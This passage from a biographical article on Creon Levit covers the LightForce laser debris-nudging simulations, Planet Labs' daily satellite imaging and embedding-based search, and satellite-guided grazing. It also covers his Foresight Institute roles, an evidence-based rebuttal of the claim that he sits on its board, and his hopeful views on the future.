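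A laser that can move debris might also worry governments whose satellites pass overhead. Mason and colleagues wrote that the laser was an unlikely weapon because its 5 kilowatts was far less than military systems use, and they suggested an international project to ease suspicion. The low power is a good reason not to fear that the beam would burn through a satellite. But they also wrote that building the system would complete many of the technical and political steps toward a much stronger laser that could remove debris from orbit, which gives other governments a reason to remain wary. They did not settle who owns a piece of debris or who would be liable if the laser pushed it into something else.

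The laser and telescope would cost an estimated $3 million to $6 million, not counting the flexible mirror and the tracking equipment. A first demonstration at an existing observatory might cost $1 million to $2 million.

### The LightForce simulations

By 2012, the project was called LightForce and had partners at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and EOS Space Systems, the company that runs the Mount Stromlo station. In *LightForce*, Stupl, Mason and colleagues (2012) dropped the fixed standard of 200 meters a day and instead counted a push as successful if it moved an object farther than the uncertainty in that object's position caused by unpredictable air density.

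They applied this test to 7,366 objects below 2,000 kilometers, about 70% of those larger than 10 centimeters. The calculation assumed light only as strong as sunlight, which they thought a 10-kilowatt laser could easily provide. One station in Australia could move 40% of the objects, and ten stations at a latitude of 45 degrees could move 76%. These figures include any shift larger than the uncertainty, and Stupl and his co-authors warned that the results would be worse if they required a shift of at least 10 or 100 meters.

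The results also depended on when a station could find its targets. Telescopes could easily spot debris only around dawn and dusk, when it was sunlit against a dark sky. This restriction reduced the share to 14% for one station and 42% for ten, and the team considered it prohibitive unless it could be overcome. In tests at Mount Stromlo, they tracked many pieces of debris under these conditions, including part of a satellite about 600 kilometers up. Early results suggested that the new measurements would make the same object easier to find again. Later work has made the problem look more manageable. *Daylight space debris laser ranging* describes a station that measures the distance to debris by day with a 16-watt pulsed laser, using filters and a narrow field of view to block most of the skylight.

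The next study, *LightForce Photon-Pressure Collision Avoidance*, looked at predicted close approaches, or conjunctions, instead of single objects. Stupl, Faber and colleagues presented it in September 2013, with Levit as the last of five authors. They simulated about 11,400 objects in low orbit over 30 days and found 2,561 conjunctions with a collision probability above one in a million. They then simulated 20-kilowatt lasers in Antarctica, Hawaii, Australia and Alaska, which could start pushing 48 hours before each conjunction. The lasers reduced the collision probability to below one in a million for 69% of the conjunctions. For the most dangerous one, it fell from about 3% to 1.4 in a million.

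In a shorter simulation of the same kind, a single 10-kilowatt laser in Antarctica lowered the collision probability below one in a million for 48% of the conjunctions, and four sites with twenty lasers each did so for 95%. The single laser also cut the expected number of collisions by about 72%. This reduction is larger than 48% because the most dangerous conjunctions contribute most to the expected number, and a conjunction can become much safer without its collision probability falling below one in a million.

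The simulation ignored clouds and let a station push any number of objects at once, although a telescope can follow only one. The 30-day list averages about 85 new conjunctions a day. With 48 hours allowed for each, roughly 170 would be pending at any time. Mason and colleagues had estimated in 2011 that one station could handle about ten objects a day, so the 69% figure looks too high for four single telescopes. The reduction in expected collisions is more believable, because only 263 of the conjunctions, about nine a day, had a collision probability above one in 100,000, and the stations could deal with those first. The researchers made much the same argument and planned to include the one-object limit in later work.

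Yang, Nelson and colleagues (2015), in *LightForce Photon-Pressure Collision Avoidance*, reported a simulation of a full year, which the group had first presented in 2014. They used the same four sites and laser power, updated the plan for the lasers every week, and checked whether the pushes might cause new conjunctions. The lasers reduced the number of conjunctions with a collision probability above one in a million by 85%, from about 30,000. The sum of the collision probabilities fell by 94% according to the results section and by 90% according to the conclusion. The conditions for switching on a laser still included no limit on how many objects a station could push at once.

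Levit is a co-author of the journal version, *LightForce photon-pressure collision avoidance* (Yang, Nelson and colleagues, 2016), but not of that conference paper. The journal version has 17 authors and appeared after he had left for Planet Labs. Its abstract gives the same 85% figure.

The remaining 15% includes some of the worst cases. The push stops growing once an object is wider than the beam, but heavier objects need a larger push. In the 2011 simulations, every object above 100 kilograms drifted by less than 100 meters a day. The laser therefore cannot do much when two dead satellites or rocket stages are about to collide, and those collisions produce the most debris. When Yang and colleagues tried out new software for simulating the coming decades, the first collision in their example was between two rocket stages 850 kilometers up and created more than 5,000 fragments. This was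 one simulated future, not a forecast, but LightForce could not prevent a collision of this kind.

The group replied that a station could still protect heavy objects from smaller ones by moving the smaller ones. That would prevent some large collisions, but it might not prevent enough to stop the growth of debris. Mason and colleagues had suggested in 2011 that a single station might reverse the Kessler syndrome, but in 2015 the group was still building the software to test this.

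All the percentages in these studies come from calculations. The group tracked debris with telescopes, but none of the papers reports a test in which a laser changed an object's orbit.

### Later work in Europe

Researchers in Europe have continued to study the method. In another conceptual study, Scharring (2021), of the German Aerospace Center, and his co-authors examined networks of stations that would track debris and push it with light. They found that pushing an object on several passes could make the method 10 to 100 times more effective, and judged that the method might eventually reduce the collision rate significantly.

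The European Space Agency has its own project, OMLET, for moving objects in orbit with laser light. Sharing a method with NASA's LightForce does not show that OMLET grew out of it, and the agency was connected with the idea before the NASA project began. Levit and Marshall wrote in their 2010 paper that the idea of pushing debris with light first came up in July 2009, in discussions with the agency's Rüdiger Jehn.

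## Planet Labs and his role at the Foresight Institute

While Levit and William Marshall were working out how to push debris with light, Marshall was also starting a satellite company. In 2010, according to the podcast episode *Planet Will Marshall and Robbie Schingler*, he and Schingler, who also worked for NASA, set up the company in their garage. They left their NASA jobs to build small, relatively cheap satellites that would photograph the Earth every day. Marshall already had some experience with small satellites as co-principal investigator on PhoneSat, a NASA project that built tiny satellites around ordinary smartphones, according to The Great Simplification's *Planetary Insights*.

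Levit joined Planet Labs in 2015. The available biographies don't say whether Marshall, its chief executive, recruited him or whether Levit had also worked with Schingler at NASA Ames.

Levit's biographies list him as chief technologist, director of research and development, and Planet Fellow at Planet. He may not have held all three titles from the start. Weinstein and Heying call him chief technologist since 2015, but The Long Now Foundation and the host of the Finding Genius Podcast mention only the research and development post. Foresight Institute still listed all three titles in July 2026, and no later source confirms or contradicts them. The Galileo Project, a Harvard program that looks for evidence of extraterrestrial technology, also lists him among its people.

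### Photographing the Earth every day

Levit described the fleet in his undated interview with the Finding Genius Podcast. Planet had launched more than 300 satellites, and about half were still in orbit. Most of the working ones were small satellites that together photographed all the Earth's land and coastal waters every day, with each pixel covering a square about 5 meters across. Another 15, called SkySats, took sharper pictures of chosen places, at about 80 centimeters per pixel. Planet had acquired the first SkySats from Google, along with the company that built them. Planet now gives the resolution of its near-daily images as 3 meters.

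Levit explained that the sharpness of a well-made satellite camera depends on the width of its telescope compared with the wavelength of the light. The usual formula for the smallest detail a telescope can separate is:

smallest detail = 1.22 × wavelength × distance ÷ telescope width

He said the SkySat telescopes are 35 centimeters wide and the fleet flies no higher than about 450 kilometers. For green light, with a wavelength of half a millionth of a meter, the formula gives a resolution of 78 centimeters, very close to his figure. Near-infrared light has a wavelength almost twice as long, so the same telescope blurs anything smaller than about 1.4 meters. When the host asked about a resolution of one centimeter, Levit said physics pretty much ruled it out. By the formula, it would take a telescope 27 meters wide, and turbulent air would still blur the picture. He put the practical limit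 at around six inches on a perfect day.

Levit argued that daily pictures are useful even for fields and forests, which rarely change much overnight, because clouds hide any given place about half the time, and some places much more often. If a place is cloudy six days out of seven, a satellite that passes every day gets a clear view about once a week, while one that passes once a week gets a clear view about every seven weeks, long enough to miss most of a growing season.

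He named governments, farmers, insurers and scientists among the users of the images. He also said the images had revealed human rights violations and military activity that governments had denied, though he gave no examples.

### Searching the images

The satellites were then sending down about seven terabytes a day, far more than people could look through. "The processing is kind of where the action is now," Levit said. Planet was shifting from having customers download pictures to letting them run their own software on its computers. A customer could, for example, find every road built in an area over the past six months and graph the number.

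That example uses a program trained to recognize roads. Marshall had proposed something similar in a 2018 TED talk. Weil and Zolli recall in *Queryable Earth* that he asked the audience to imagine searching the Earth's surface as they searched the internet, with AI indexing ships, trees and buildings. The weakness of such an index is that somebody has to decide in advance what to include. A customer looking for flooded orchards, for example, needs a program trained to find them.

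Embeddings avoid much of that work. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents an image or text, and similar items have similar numbers. Planet Labs is working with the chip company Nvidia to turn its daily images into embeddings and make a searchable map of the Earth. Levit spoke on the same subject in December 2025, in a talk called "AI for Satellite Imaging" at Vision Weekend, the Foresight Institute's main conference series. In its accounts of its search tools, Planet doesn't name the people who built them, so Levit's part in the work is unclear.

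A system of this kind cuts each day's images into small square tiles, and a neural network converts each tile into an embedding, which is a list of numbers. A second network, trained together with the first on pictures and their captions, converts written phrases into lists of the same length. The computer can compare a phrase with a tile by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. If it has scaled every list to the same magnitude, a higher total means a closer match. A user can also choose a tile and search for others like it.

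Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but three are enough to show how the system could find changes between two dates. Suppose the embedding of the phrase "construction site" is (0, 1, 0), and that of a tile of farmland in March is (0.96, 0.28, 0). The tile's score for the phrase is 0 × 0.96 + 1 × 0.28 + 0 × 0, or 0.28. By September builders have cleared the field, and the tile's embedding is (0.28, 0.96, 0), which scores 0.96. The score has risen by 0.68, so the tile goes near the top of the results.

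A site already under construction in March might score 0.96 on both dates, so it would come up in a search for construction sites but not in a search for new ones. Snow is harder to handle because it changes the whole picture. If snow turns another farmland tile from (0.96, 0.28, 0) into (0, 0.28, 0.96), a program that looks for any large change will flag it. A search for new construction will ignore it, because its "construction site" score stays at 0.28. Real networks do not separate snow from building work this neatly.

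Planet Labs' *How Agentic AI Transforms Earth Observation Into Actionable Intelligence* states that the fleet covers the land and 20 million square kilometers of open water every day, or about 170 million square kilometers. If each tile were 256 pixels wide and each pixel covered 3 meters, one day's images would fill nearly 290 million tiles. At two bytes per value, an uncompressed tile with four colors takes up about 524 kilobytes, while an embedding of 768 numbers takes up 1.5 kilobytes, about 340 times less. These sizes are only examples, but they show why searching embeddings takes much less computing than searching the pictures themselves.

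The network has to discard most of the detail in the tile to achieve this saving. A new warehouse that fills a quarter of the picture will probably change the embedding a great deal, but a parked truck covers only a few pixels at this resolution and may hardly change it.

Planet has demonstrated a chat-based search tool, which was in private beta when the company described it. If a user asks for construction sites in Florida, for example, the tool searches the archive and marks matches on a map within seconds. In a slower research mode, it examines a site over time, adds public information and writes an illustrated report. Planet says this mode can pick out details such as orange cranes. A crane's arm is usually narrower than one 3-meter pixel, so detecting cranes probably requires the sharper images.

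The demonstration shows that the software can find some construction sites, but Planet gave no figures for how many it missed or how many of its results were wrong. Florida has about 139,000 square kilometers of land, which would fill about 236,000 tiles of the size above. If the software wrongly flagged one tile in a thousand, it would report about 236 sites that did not exist. That error rate might be acceptable to someone looking for a few examples, but not to an official counting sites in a county with only 20. To measure the accuracy, someone would have to count both kinds of error in an area where the true sites are known, perhaps from building permits and visits.

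### Satellite data for grazing

When the podcast host asked for surprising uses of the images, Levit described a company in New Zealand that was using Planet's data to tell ranchers when the grass in each paddock was ready for grazing. He said that grazing too early or too late harms the grass, the soil and the animals, and that well-timed grazing helps perennial grasses grow deeper roots and store more carbon in the soil. He wanted to see the method used worldwide and thought it could provide food "in a carbon-negative manner".

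Satellite images can show the state of grass because healthy leaves absorb red light and strongly reflect near-infrared light. A common measure subtracts the red reflection from the near-infrared reflection and divides the result by their sum. Thick grass that reflects 50% of near-infrared light and 5% of red light scores 0.45 ÷ 0.55, or 0.82. Bare soil that reflects 30% of near-infrared and 20% of red scores 0.2. At 5 meters per pixel, a one-hectare paddock has 400 pixels, enough to compare one corner with another. In tall, dense grass, the score levels off while the grass keeps growing, so the measure is better for detecting grass that is too short than grass that is too long.

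Better timing could plausibly help a rancher, who could check it against the grass in the field. The carbon claim is much harder to establish. Cattle and sheep emit methane, a strong greenhouse gas, so the soil would have to store enough extra carbon to outweigh it, and soil cannot gain carbon indefinitely. Levit gave no measurements of the methane or the stored carbon in the interview.

He returned to the subject at a Foresight space workshop in 2023. According to the Foresight Institute's summary, he discussed using space technology to guide grazing and the movement of animals, criticized industrial single-crop farms, and called aquaculture the next frontier in sustainable farming. He also acknowledged that it was hard to design policies that reward farmers for changing their methods.

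### Host, speaker and senior fellow

Levit's recent work with the Foresight Institute began with its space group, a series of talks and discussions. He hosted the group's launch, an off-the-record event that the institute lists without a date, and was still the group's host in 2022.

The same list of events includes two speakers connected to Levit's earlier career. Pete Worden directed NASA Ames until March 2015 and may have been the director whom Levit served as special assistant. Mike McCulloch, of the University of Plymouth, gave a talk on new physics, cheaper launches and interstellar travel. McCulloch hopes his theory of inertia will allow thrust without propellant. Joe Firmage had a similar hope when Levit ran experiments for him two decades earlier. The list does not show who invited McCulloch.

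On 28 October 2022, the Foresight Institute released *On space and the long-term future*, a podcast interview with Levit. It was part of Existential Hope, a Foresight program that collects hopeful scenarios for the future. According to the episode description in the institute's *Existential Hope Podcast*, the interview covers whether humans are alone in the universe, what a human future in space could look like, and what Levit would advise Elon Musk about founding a self-sufficient colony.

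His other Foresight recordings include a fireside chat at a 2023 Existential Hope event and *If Space is the Answer, What is the Question?*, a talk at the 2024 Vision Weekend in the United States. The latest is the December 2025 talk on satellite images.

Foresight called Levit a senior fellow in its article about the 2022 podcast and its summary of the 2023 talk, but lists him as a "senior research fellow" in his current profile. Nothing suggests that his role changed with the title, and Foresight gives no date for his appointment.

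The institute also runs a yearly fellowship, which may have different terms. Its *New bio and nanotech grantees x hope* offers the 2026 fellows introductions to funders and mentors, membership in a seminar group, and paid travel to a workshop and a Vision Weekend. None of these benefits gives a fellow a part in running the institute.

### The claim that he is a board member

Some descriptions of Levit call him a member of Foresight's board, which would be a different position from his fellowship. The directors of an American nonprofit corporation govern it. They vote on matters such as its budget and choice of chief executive, and the law requires them to act with reasonable care and in the organization's interest. In 2024, Foresight's directors oversaw $9.4 million in revenue and $3.7 million in spending. A fellow has no such duties and no vote on the board, but the same person can hold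 both positions, so Levit's fellowship does not rule out a board seat.

The best evidence is Form 990, the annual tax return on which a nonprofit must name everyone who served as a director or officer during the year, paid or not. ProPublica's *The Foresight Institute* lists the names from the returns for 2013 to 2024. Levit does not appear in any of those twelve years, though James Bennett, who co-founded two private launch companies, appears in all of them. A lack of pay cannot explain Levit's absence, because most of the directors listed were unpaid.

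ProPublica has Foresight's returns going back to 2001, but its summaries don't name directors for 2001 to 2012. Levit could have served on the board in those years, or before them, without appearing in the later lists.

The best source for the period after 2024 is Foresight Institute's *About*, which in June 2026 listed six people under "Oversight": Christine Peterson, Dean Tribble, Sonia Arrison, James Bennett, Brandon Goldman and Carrie Radomski. Peterson, who co-founded the institute, is not among the directors and officers on the 2024 return. She may have rejoined the board since then, or the heading may cover more than the board. Levit is not listed even under this possibly broader heading. An older set of directors' biographies on the institute's events site also omits him. It has the same five unpaid directors and officers as the 2022 and 2023 returns, so it probably dates from about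 then.

The claim that Levit is a board member is therefore unsupported. He might have joined after June 2026, but no announcement of an appointment has been found. The mistake may come from his Foresight profile, which mentions his positions on the advisory boards of several aerospace and biotechnology companies. Advisory board members normally have no power to govern.

### His views on AI and the future

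Levit's recorded remarks on AI are mostly about its use on satellite images. In the Finding Genius interview, he said most people seemed convinced that machine learning would turn the huge number of images into simpler facts, such as how many houses people had built or how many acres had burned. The available transcript and summaries of his talks contain no statement on AI risk or alignment, but they cover only part of what he has said in public.

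Foresight Institute's *Foresight Senior Fellow Creon Levit on Existential Hope Podcast* describes Levit's vision of a good future as the basis for a short-story contest with a $250 reward. He imagines a world in which everyone has love, community, technology and adventure, without severe hardship or fear. He thinks this depends on a change in human nature, not just on machines. The change would start with individuals, who would have to "fall in love with their lives" and with other people, civilization and the future.

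Levit anticipated the objection that human nature never changes. He argued that slavery, brutal combat and war had once been commonplace but were now anomalies and disappearing, and that countries no longer benefited from invading others. The abolition of legal slavery is good evidence that societies can give up practices that once seemed permanent, but weaker evidence that human nature changes, because laws, wealth and the fear of punishment can change how people behave without changing what they want. His argument about war was also awkward in 2022, the year Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Levit acknowledged that suffering and danger remained, and said that people were changing slowly and unevenly.

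These are his own opinions. When he appeared on Weinstein and Heying's DarkHorse podcast, they included a notice that he was not speaking for Planet, NASA or Foresight.
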